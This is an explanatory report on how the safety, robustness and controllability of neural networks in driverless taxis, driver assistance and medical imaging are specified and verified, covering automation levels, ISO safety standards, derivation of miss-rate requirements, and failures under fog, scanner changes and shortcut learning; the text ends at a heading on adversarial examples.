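# Verifying the safety, robustness and controllability of AI in perception, medicine and transport

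## What are these systems, and what do safe, robust and controllable mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does work in which a mistake can injure someone. Hospitals use it to read scans and to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. Carmakers sell it as driver assistance, and a few companies run driverless taxis. Most of these products are built around a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Engineers have established methods for showing that a conventional program in an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe enough to rely on. These methods assume that someone understands how the program works, but nobody understands a neural network in the detail required. It is therefore partly an open question what would count as showing that such a system is safe and that people can keep it under control. The answer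 also depends on what the system does and who is watching it.

### Two systems, from sensor to action

A screening mammogram is a set of low-dose X-ray images, usually two of each breast. A detection network takes the brightness of every pixel as input and scores each region by how strongly it resembles the cancers in its training examples. Ordinary software then marks every region whose score exceeds a threshold. A radiologist looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The network can affect the patient only by influencing the radiologist, who may overlook a tumour that the software left unmarked or recall a healthy woman because of a false mark.

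A driverless taxi starts in much the same way. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce streams of numbers, and neural networks turn them into a description of the surroundings. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides such a vehicle into two parts. The perception system builds and updates a model of the world that covers where the other road users are, how the road runs and what the signs mean. The action system uses that model to plan a move, such as merging between two cars, then operates the accelerator, brakes and steering. The cycle repeats for as long as the car drives. No person checks the description before the car acts on it, so if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, a planner that relies on the model will plan as though she were not there.

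When the taxi's software cannot confidently interpret a scene, such as an unclear construction zone, a remote worker advises it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) reports testimony by Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, that this role is strictly advisory and that the driving system keeps final authority. Waymo also told a US senator that its staff had never driven a car remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

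The staffing figures fit that account. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, too many for one person to watch the road for at once. (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet has since grown to about 4,000.) These are the company's own statements. The Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026) argued that a car with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards on remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel. In August, the industry consortium AVSC (2026) published voluntary guidance on training and assessing remote assistants.

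The supervisor is a third role, between the radiologist and the remote assistant. This is a driver who remains responsible for a car that steers itself. Whether people do any of these jobs well is an empirical question that can't be answered from the job titles.

### Levels of automation

Cars have a standard scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It sorts driving features into levels by how much of the driving task they perform on a sustained basis. Momentary help, such as a collision warning or automatic emergency braking, does not raise a car's level.

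| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives, within stated conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives and brings itself to a safe stop, within stated conditions | Need not be there |
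| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Need not be there |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE calls systems up to Level 2 driver support, or driver assistance, and those from Level 3 up automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task. Responsibility tends to shift there too. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver remains responsible at Level 2, while the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. This has affected the market. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, citing weak demand, while hands-free Level 2 systems spread. A car can therefore have a lower level than another even though it can handle more roads. The level describes what the driver and the system must each do, not how safe the car is.

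Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 on the SAE scale of driving automation. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists no system at Level 5 as of early 2026.

Medicine has no single scale that is as widely used, but the range is comparable. At one end, software gives clinicians information, such as the volume of a tumour or a risk score. Detection aids mark regions of an image that a clinician still reads in full. Triage software goes further and changes the order in which clinicians see cases, or how many clinicians look at each one. At the other end, some products that screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease issue a result that no clinician checks against the image.

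One network can occupy several of these positions. Suppose a hospital first uses its mammography network to place marks on mammograms for radiologists, and later stops having radiologists read the mammograms that the network scores low. The network is the same, but a tumour it misses may now go undetected when a radiologist might have caught it. We can therefore judge whether a network is safe only if we know what it is used for.

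### Safe, verified, validated, robust

In engineering, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. "Unreasonable" implies that some risk remains and that society decides how much is acceptable. As Rueß and Burton (2022) remark in *Safe AI*, what counts as sufficiently safe depends heavily on the social context. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop held that year, found no single concise definition of safety in use across the field. It also notes that automation changes the risk, because a whole fleet making the same unsafe choice due to a shared flaw does more harm than one bad driver.

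*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018), the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, is narrower than the general definition of safety because it covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A short circuit in the braking computer is a malfunction, but a perception network that runs as built, on healthy hardware, and still fails to detect a cyclist is not obviously one. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate, which include many of the worrying failures of neural networks.

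A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. If a car's world model omits a pedestrian, that is a hazard even if she stays on the pavement and no harm results. Measures against one hazard can introduce another. For example, an emergency brake meant to prevent collisions can cause one if a shadow triggers it on a motorway.

Assurance involves both verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones for real use. Suppose the taxi is required to detect every pedestrian over one metre tall within 50 metres. Tests could verify that it does, and it could still run over a toddler because the requirement leaves out anyone shorter. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot, because it rests on assumptions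 about the world outside the system. They count those assumptions among the most error-prone parts of assurance.

Any requirement includes the conditions under which it applies. A system's operating conditions are the roads, weather, patients or equipment its designers had in mind; for vehicles, the J3016 term is "operational design domain". *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes broad agreement that current systems cannot handle everything a human driver can, so makers confine them to such a domain. These limits are easier to set for vehicles than for medical systems. A taxi company can restrict its cars to one city, but a hospital does not choose its patients in the same way, and *Science of Safe AI* warns that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

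A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. A new make of X-ray machine or a first snowfall can cause one. A model is robust if it still performs acceptably when its inputs differ in such ways. Researchers often study a much narrower property, local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. They usually test this with adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to make the network give a wrong answer, often by changes too small for a person to notice.

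A robust system can still be useless. A mammography network that answered "no cancer" to every image would be perfectly robust, but it would miss every cancer. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that assured accuracy is what matters for perception, and that robustness is only part of it.

### Two meanings of controllability

In ISO 26262, controllability is a rating of how well a driver could control a dangerous situation. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and score each one for severity (S), exposure (E, how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (C). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the C rating assumes an average driver in suitable condition and runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Together, the three scores determine an integrity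 level from A to D, with D the strictest. An event with the worst scores, E4, S3 and C3, gets level D. If the severity and exposure are the same but nearly any driver could steer out of danger (C1), the level drops to B, because the standard relies on the driver to prevent harm.

The same paper notes that from Level 3 upward the controllability rating generally rises to C3, because the system can no longer take credit for a driver. The occupant may be blind or may never have learned to drive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that older parts of the vehicle on which the automated system depends also inherit the stricter level, so engineers must analyse them again. There is some room for argument about whose actions count towards controllability. The entry in FAME's *Controllability* (2025), a European glossary that follows the 2018 edition of the standard,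 includes passengers and people near the vehicle. A pedestrian who jumps clear might therefore improve the rating, though it would be strange to rely on that for safety.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to put the vehicle's own backup in the driver's place. They ask whether the car can hand over to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as pulling onto the shoulder, and reach a low-risk stop before the fault leads to harm. They grade this ability from T0 (best) to T3 (worst), once for what the design promises and once for what tests support in a particular scene, and take the difference:

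ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose a car is supposed to manage a T1 pull-over, but the shoulder is blocked and the evidence supports only T2. Then ΔT = 1, meaning that the claim exceeds the evidence by one class. The idea is sensible but still only a proposal, and the thresholds between classes need calibration. Half of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

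ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers AI systems of every kind and defines controllability more broadly, as the property of a system that allows a controller to intervene in how it functions. The system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be an authorised human, another external agent, or a separate control mechanism inside the same product. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions is out of control. The specification also classes any uncertain state as unsafe.

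By those conditions, Waymo's remote assistants are not quite controllers when they give advice, because the car does not have to follow it. An onboard backup that can stop the car whatever the main software proposes comes closer. Remotely supported vehicles need such a mechanism anyway because, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) observes, they must have an automatic fallback for when the connection drops.

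A system can be controllable in one sense but not the other. The brake pedal in a Level 2 car always works, so the driver can intervene, but if the car swerves half a second before impact, she cannot avert the harm, and the event rates C3. A useful working definition needs both ideas: controllability is the ability of a person or a backup system to intervene in time and bring the system to a safe state. For the mammography network, the safe state may simply be to refer the case to a clinician without a machine opinion.

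### Why nobody can read a network like code

A conventional emergency brake might follow the rule "brake if the distance divided by the closing speed falls below 1.5 seconds". An inspector can find the line of code, ask where the figure came from, and test the brake at 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the full procedure as three checks: the specification must capture the requirements, the code must match the specification, and any code that serves no requirement must do no harm.

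A network offers no such line. Its output is a function f of the input x and of a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights w. Developers collect N examples, each an image x with a correct answer y, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the average error L small:

minimise over w: (1/N) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

This formula contains nothing specific to tumours or pedestrians. The network learns about them only from the examples, and what it learns is spread across millions or even billions of weights. The program that applies the weights is short, and engineers can check it like any other code, but even a perfect check would reveal almost nothing about which images produce a mark. A small average error on the N examples does not determine the network's output for other images. Developers hope that the network will treat similar images similarly, but nobody has a full account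 of which images it treats as similar. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

A network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, so its errors are repeatable, and its makers can test it on as many images as their resources allow. But engineers lack the kind of reason that the 1.5-second rule supplies to expect the right answer on an image that nobody has tried.

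### A chain of five claims

Engineers justify trust in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Rueß and Burton start from three properties that any such argument should establish: the specification properly captures what the system is supposed to do, the system does it under foreseeable conditions, and it causes no unacceptable harm. For machines that work among people and stay in service for years, the argument must establish two more. Full verification would then rest on five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

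1. The requirement is right. Someone has to say how many cancers the mammography network may miss, and in which women, or how early the taxi must detect a child. For a task that developers taught by example because they could not write it down, even stating the requirement is hard.

2. The network meets the requirement, throughout the operating conditions and not just on the images in the test set.

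3. The whole system is safe. A good network can sit inside a bad vehicle or a bad clinic routine, and a mediocre one inside a system that catches its errors. Rueß and Burton write the claim for an emergency brake EB as EB(S) ⊆ S: from any state in a known safe set S, braking leaves the car in S. The proof helps only if the sensors report correctly which state the car is in.

4. People, or a backup system, can intervene in time. A radiologist must be able to disagree with a mark, and in practice do so when it is wrong. The taxi must be able to stop safely with no help from anyone.

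5. All of this stays true in use. Hospitals replace scanners, cities rebuild junctions, and manufacturers send out new weights. After any of these changes, the evidence for the other four claims describes a system, or a world, that has partly gone.

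## How is a safety requirement set for a system that learned its task?

A safety requirement has to be written down before anyone can check whether a network meets it. For a driverless taxi, the obvious requirement is "detect every pedestrian". A human driver would understand that instruction, but a computer could not check it because nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of what a camera records.

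### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A camera image is a grid of brightness values. A formal specification of a pedestrian detector would be a rule that determines, without human judgment, whether a given grid contains a pedestrian. Suppose an engineer writes "an upright shape with a head, a trunk and two legs". This rule excludes a wheelchair user and a child whose hair just shows above a parked car, but includes a shop mannequin. Each fix creates new exceptions, and "head" and "leg" must also be defined in terms of pixels. An engineer who could complete the rule could program it directly and would not need to train a network.

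In their literature survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. In practice, the training examples define it, so the definition depends on the judgement of the people who labelled them. That judgement is not very stable. In one experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their earlier labels. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but labellers still have to decide whether someone riding a scooter or climbing out of a car counts as one, and the network learns whatever they decide.

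### What engineers write instead

Engineers fall back on partial specifications, which define some of the behaviour and leave the rest to data and testing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists the forms these take: plain sentences, user stories, use cases, diagrams, formal notation, and datasets that serve as the requirement. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes writing out the concepts people associate with a word such as "pedestrian" and using them to look for gaps in the training data.

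A more useful step is to move the requirement away from the image and towards the road. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a formula that is standard in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the world, S for what the system does, and R for what people want from it. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the system behaves as specified, the requirement is met. For a pedestrian crossing, R is that people cross safely, S is that the car detects the crossing and brakes, and D includes the assumption that the crossing is visible. R is not defined in terms of pixels, and an engineer can check it in a simulator by looking for collisions.

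Engineers can also specify how large the network's errors may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which bound the output of a perception network under some of its operating conditions. For example, a hypothetical contract might state that the network's estimate of the car's position in its lane is never off by more than 20 centimetres. Engineers then prove that the car stays in its lane for every error the contract allows. The proof does not require a definition of a lane marking in pixels, but engineers must still show that the real network satisfies the contract.

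Most learned systems will sometimes break any such bound, so a workable requirement also needs a duration and a probability. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues wrote one for a car that keeps itself in lane on a US highway in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025). The error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, and the allowed probability of failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

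### Danger without a fault

Such numbers start from a hazard analysis of the vehicle. Engineers take each function, such as braking, and ask what happens if it comes too late, too weakly, not at all, or when it isn't needed. They combine each deviation with a driving situation, rate the risk, and write a safety goal for every combination that matters. Then they trace each goal back to the components that could violate it, including the network.

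ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, applies this method to malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. That assumption fails for a car that has to interpret what it sees. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and usually called SOTIF, covers the remaining risk. A system can be dangerous even when every part works, because its specification left something out or its performance is too weak for some situation. SOTIF calls both functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may have no effect for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun or an unusual road layout, activates it.

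ISO illustrates this with a Level 2 car that has a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. One condition makes the car steer along a wrong path while the driver is inattentive, and another condition stops the camera from noticing the inattention. Harm requires all three at once, and none of them involves a part breaking.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

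| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: low sun hides a crossing from the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd situation nobody considered, which the car would handle | Area 3: a costume the detector would ignore, before anyone has tried it |

Engineers can test the scenarios in Area 2 directly, then improve the system or restrict where it drives until the remaining risk is acceptable. The scenarios in Area 4 are harmless, but engineers cannot count them as evidence of safety in advance. Area 3 is the hardest to deal with because engineers cannot write tests for scenarios that no one has thought of. They can only search for these scenarios through long road trials, randomised simulation and monitoring of cars in service, and estimate how many remain undiscovered.

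Bennaceur and colleagues automated part of that search for an emergency brake in the CARLA driving simulator. A program generated combinations of pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather, and the team looked for runs in which the car failed to brake properly. They found failures with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. The team distinguishes three responses: change the system, refine the requirement, or narrow the operating conditions, for instance by excluding extreme fog. Narrowing the conditions takes the least work, but it protects people only if the car can detect that it has driven into fog. The search covers only the factors its designers thought to vary, and the team does not claim to find every failure.

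### Four yardsticks for "safe enough"

Hazard analysis identifies what must not happen, but somebody still has to decide how often it may happen anyway.

SOTIF requires that a system pose **no unreasonable risk**, and it leaves the figure to the manufacturer. ISO allows the criterion to be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres derived from traffic statistics, or a principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can also be a comparison: an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers already handle. Two manufacturers could meet this requirement with quite different accident rates, so it gives regulators a poor basis for comparing them.

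Lawmakers favour requiring a system to be **as good as a competent and careful driver**. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping both use nearly those words. The standard excuses crashes that a good driver could not have avoided. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, a driver who takes three quarters of a second to react reaches her before touching the brake. A computer might have reacted sooner and hit her at a lower speed, so the standard can excuse harm that the machine could have reduced. Others object that the standard is too strict. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that holding automated cars back until they are nearly perfect leads to more deaths, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime.

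**Better than the average human** is the weaker test that their argument supports. An annex to another standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), describes a version of it called "positive risk balance". The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could pass and still drive worse than a sober adult. The test also considers only the total, so the balance would be positive if total deaths fell from 100 to 80 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has objected to the test because the people who bear the new risk may not be the ones who benefit.

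Medical trials usually test whether software is **non-inferior to clinicians**, meaning that it is no worse than doctors by more than a margin the researchers fix beforehand. If radiologists find 80% of cancers and the margin is five percentage points, software that finds 77% can pass, provided the trial is large enough to rule out a true figure below 75%. Accepting slightly worse performance makes sense when the software also saves time or reaches patients who would otherwise wait. Trial statisticians worry about "biocreep": if each new product only has to come within a margin of the last one, standards can fall over time without any single trial failing.

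### From a crash rate to a miss rate

Engineers have to turn the safety target into an allowable failure rate for the network. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, and society tolerates one failure to brake in 10 million miles. The car would have 10,000 such encounters over that distance, so it may fail in one encounter out of 10,000.

A detector looks at many frames per second, and one missed frame rarely matters. Suppose that the car fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in ten decisive frames in a row. Let q be the share of frames in which it misses a pedestrian who is there. If the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of ten in a row is q¹⁰, and

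q¹⁰ = 1/10,000, so q ≈ 0.40

The detector may miss 40% of frames and still meet the target. But if the misses are fully correlated, the detector sees a given pedestrian in all ten frames or in none. Ten misses are then as likely as one, so q must be at most 1/10,000, or 0.01%. This requirement is about 4,000 times stricter, although the road and the tolerated risk are the same.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Let r be the chance that the detector misses a frame when it has just missed the previous one. Ten misses in a row then have probability q × r⁹, and the same safety target gives these limits:

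| Chance that another miss follows a miss (r) | Frames the detector may miss (q) |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 40% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.03% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 0.01% |

The correlation between missed detections in successive frames therefore determines the requirement, and it is very likely to be high. Successive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same streetlight, and whatever made the network miss her in one frame is usually still there in the next.

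A test that reports only the share of missed frames cannot reveal the problem, because two detectors can each miss about 10% of frames and still fail at very different rates. One that misses frames at random fails in one encounter out of 10 billion. Another never detects one pedestrian in 1,000, which adds only a tenth of a percentage point to its miss rate but makes it fail ten times as often as the target allows.

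Simulations support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle with an imperfect detector. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames detected, which stopped making a difference above about 75%. How long a gap can last before it becomes dangerous depends on the rest of the car. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) adds that engineers need a separate formula for each set of conditions, because weather can change how single-frame errors combine into dangerous sequences.

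The exposure figure, one encounter per 1,000 miles in the example, needs evidence too. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates the equivalent figure from recorded motorway traffic and multiplies it by the perception error rate to get the vehicle's failure rate. The calculation assumes that misses do not depend on speed, which the paper acknowledges may not be quite true.

### Two published derivations

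The closest real counterpart to the example is in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The target is fairly lenient because the pilot is also watching for the sign. The network's part of the system may miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Assuming misses are independent, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and sets the limit at 10%. If the misses were fully correlated, the same target would allow only 0.02%.

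Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but says he uses the independence assumption only to set requirements, and that engineers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences. This defence holds only if they test the target for whole taxi operations as well as the 10% limit. A network could meet the 10% limit but fail to detect one sign in a hundred in any image, giving a failure rate 50 times the target. Such testing requires a lot of data. Pai calculates that estimating even the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent images, and frames from one video do not count as independent.

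Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues account for correlation between errors in their lane-keeping study. They start from a target of fewer than one vehicle failure in 100 million hours and derive the 143-frame limit from it, then scores for the network. They exclude errors that a particular input triggers every time, because developers must find and remove them. For errors that persist because neighbouring frames look alike, they assume that the risk grows by a constant factor from frame to frame, and they calculate a required accuracy of 97.3%. They then lower this to 88.9%, which permits four times as many errors, arguing that the rest of the architecture and the results of offline validation allow it. They leave the full derivation to later work, so the treatment of correlation is the weakest step in the chain.

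### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Few developers derive a requirement in this way. Most compare detectors by standard scores. The best known, mean average precision (mAP), rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it raises false alarms. Errors of the same size affect the score equally, whether the detector places a lorry two metres too close or two metres too far away, though only the second error is likely to make the car brake late.

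In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran detectors in a simulated car and measured how closely several scores tracked the collision rate. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.699 for mean average precision (mAP) and 0.925 for a score the researchers designed, which also checks whether the detector's box covers the whole object and places it no farther away than it is. In a separate experiment, they trained a driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. In a dataset of simulated accidents, *EPSM* (2025) likewise found safety-critical errors that conventional scores had missed.

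*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), however, recommends the older, standard scores for rough comparisons between models. It ran 16 detectors in CARLA and found that all of these scores correlated strongly with driving results, some at about 0.90 with the number of collisions. The two findings are compatible, since the strength of a correlation depends on which detectors and simulated roads the researchers choose. Even a perfectly correlated score would only rank the detectors correctly, and would not show that the best one fails in fewer than one encounter out of 10,000.

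### What perception teams do

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest that they rarely derive a miss rate cleanly from a crash rate. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies. They found it hard to specify requirements in advance and relied heavily on scenarios and descriptions of the operating conditions. They struggled to break requirements down into parts, to put numbers on quality, and to specify data and labels. They also had trouble detecting when a car leaves its operating conditions, which undermines the simple remedy of excluding fog from those conditions.

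In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly in the Swedish car industry, between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to describe the backlog that builds up when a team retrains a model or fits a better sensor but has not yet updated the requirements documents or repeated the tests. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the study did not measure its effect on safety.

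One machine learning engineer in that study said the main performance requirement was that if a new version gets worse at something, a more important improvement elsewhere must justify it. This applies positive risk balance to a software release. It would allow a new version to get worse at detecting children if someone on the team judged its improvements elsewhere to be more important.

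## How does machine perception fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose a detector passes its tests and misses a pedestrian in only one encounter out of 10,000. That figure holds for the weather, cameras and streets in the tests. On other inputs, networks fail in four main ways: through natural corruption, such as fog or sensor noise; through other distribution shifts, such as a new scanner or city; through shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer; and through adversarial examples. (Engineers treat corruption separately from other shifts because they can simulate it.)

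### Fog, glare and noise

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, which reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the road behind her. The effect increases with distance. The first layers of a vision network respond to local differences in brightness, such as edges. In fog, their outputs weaken, and the later layers receive patterns that may never have occurred in training. Glare can be worse, because a pixel at its maximum brightness contains no information about what is behind the glare.

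In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced what became a standard test of how networks handle corrupted images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to a well-known set of photographs and measured whether a network still named the object correctly. Newer work measures what a car would do. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-weight model that takes camera images and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining it. They altered the images from 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways and compared the new paths with the original ones. The table covers five of the eight alterations.

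| Images | Average distance from the path actually driven | Paths that moved by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.00 m | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% |
| Moderate noise | 2.07 m | 48.5% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% |

Heavy fog raised the average error by less than 5%, yet it moved nearly half the paths by at least 5 metres. That figure combines the differences at all 64 points on a path, and is equivalent to about 0.6 metres at every point. Some paths moved closer to the one actually driven and others moved away, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that fog hardly matters. However, the fog was synthetic and no car drove the altered paths, so the experiment can't show how many of them were dangerous.

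Adjusting a model while it drives recovers part of the performance it loses on unfamiliar inputs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on six driving models. In severe fog, the adjustments restored 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, which reduced performance the most, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%.

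Some real crashes have also involved poor visibility. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and it was still asking Tesla for data in July, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

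### New hospitals, new patients

When a hospital replaces its scanner, a radiologist may barely notice the difference in contrast or sharpness. But a network that learned to tell "suspicious" from "normal" from the old scanner's images may misclassify the new ones.

A change of population can make the network's flags less reliable, even if the network is as accurate as before both on patients with the disease and on those without it. Suppose it finds 90% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of patients without pneumonia. On a ward where one patient in three has pneumonia, 82% of its flags are correct, but in a clinic where one in 100 has it, only 8% are correct.

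In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the X-rays from one of the training hospitals and 1% of those from the other, and a network could identify the hospital from the image. Recognising the hospital therefore helped to predict the diagnosis on X-rays from the training hospitals, but not on X-rays from elsewhere.

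That network did a single task. Newer vision-language models answer questions about any image in ordinary words, and have presumably seen far more variety in training. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) found that they still have trouble with medical images of rare anatomy.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

The hospital cue in Zech's experiment is a shortcut. It lowers average error in training, and it also raises the test score because an ordinary test set usually contains the same cue.

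One way to expose a shortcut is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, testing eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A system that had used the image to answer correctly should now change its answer.

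The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the image. Four other systems used the image, but they repeated about half of their correct answers after an image swap had made those answers wrong. A language model that received no image scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five vision-language models. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, because it nearly always said yes. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

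All eight systems have weights that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four commercial models, now superseded, on 60 Italian medical questions that require an image. When the researchers replaced the image, accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points for one model and by only 2.4 for another, which suggests that the second hardly used the images.

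### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose that all the training and test images of tumours show a rough texture and also happen to have a technician's mark in the corner. One network learns to detect tumours by the texture and another by the mark. Both classify every test image correctly, but the second fails when a hospital stops using the mark. Researchers call this problem underspecification, because the training data and test score don't determine which of many possible networks the developer ends up with.

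Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that a network's performance on unfamiliar inputs can vary even when developers change nothing on purpose. They trained the same network several times on the same retinal photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. The copies performed about equally well on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but differed more on photographs from a type absent from it. A developer who retrains a network and gets the same score therefore can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one.

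Two systems in the chest X-ray study got similar scores despite behaving very differently. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 47.9% and answered yes to every question, while Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 46.6% and answered yes to only 8% of the questions about whether a finding was present. In a clinic, the first would flag every patient and the second would miss most disease. Because these are different models rather than copies of one, the comparison illustrates underspecification but does not prove it.

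### Small changes chosen to do harm

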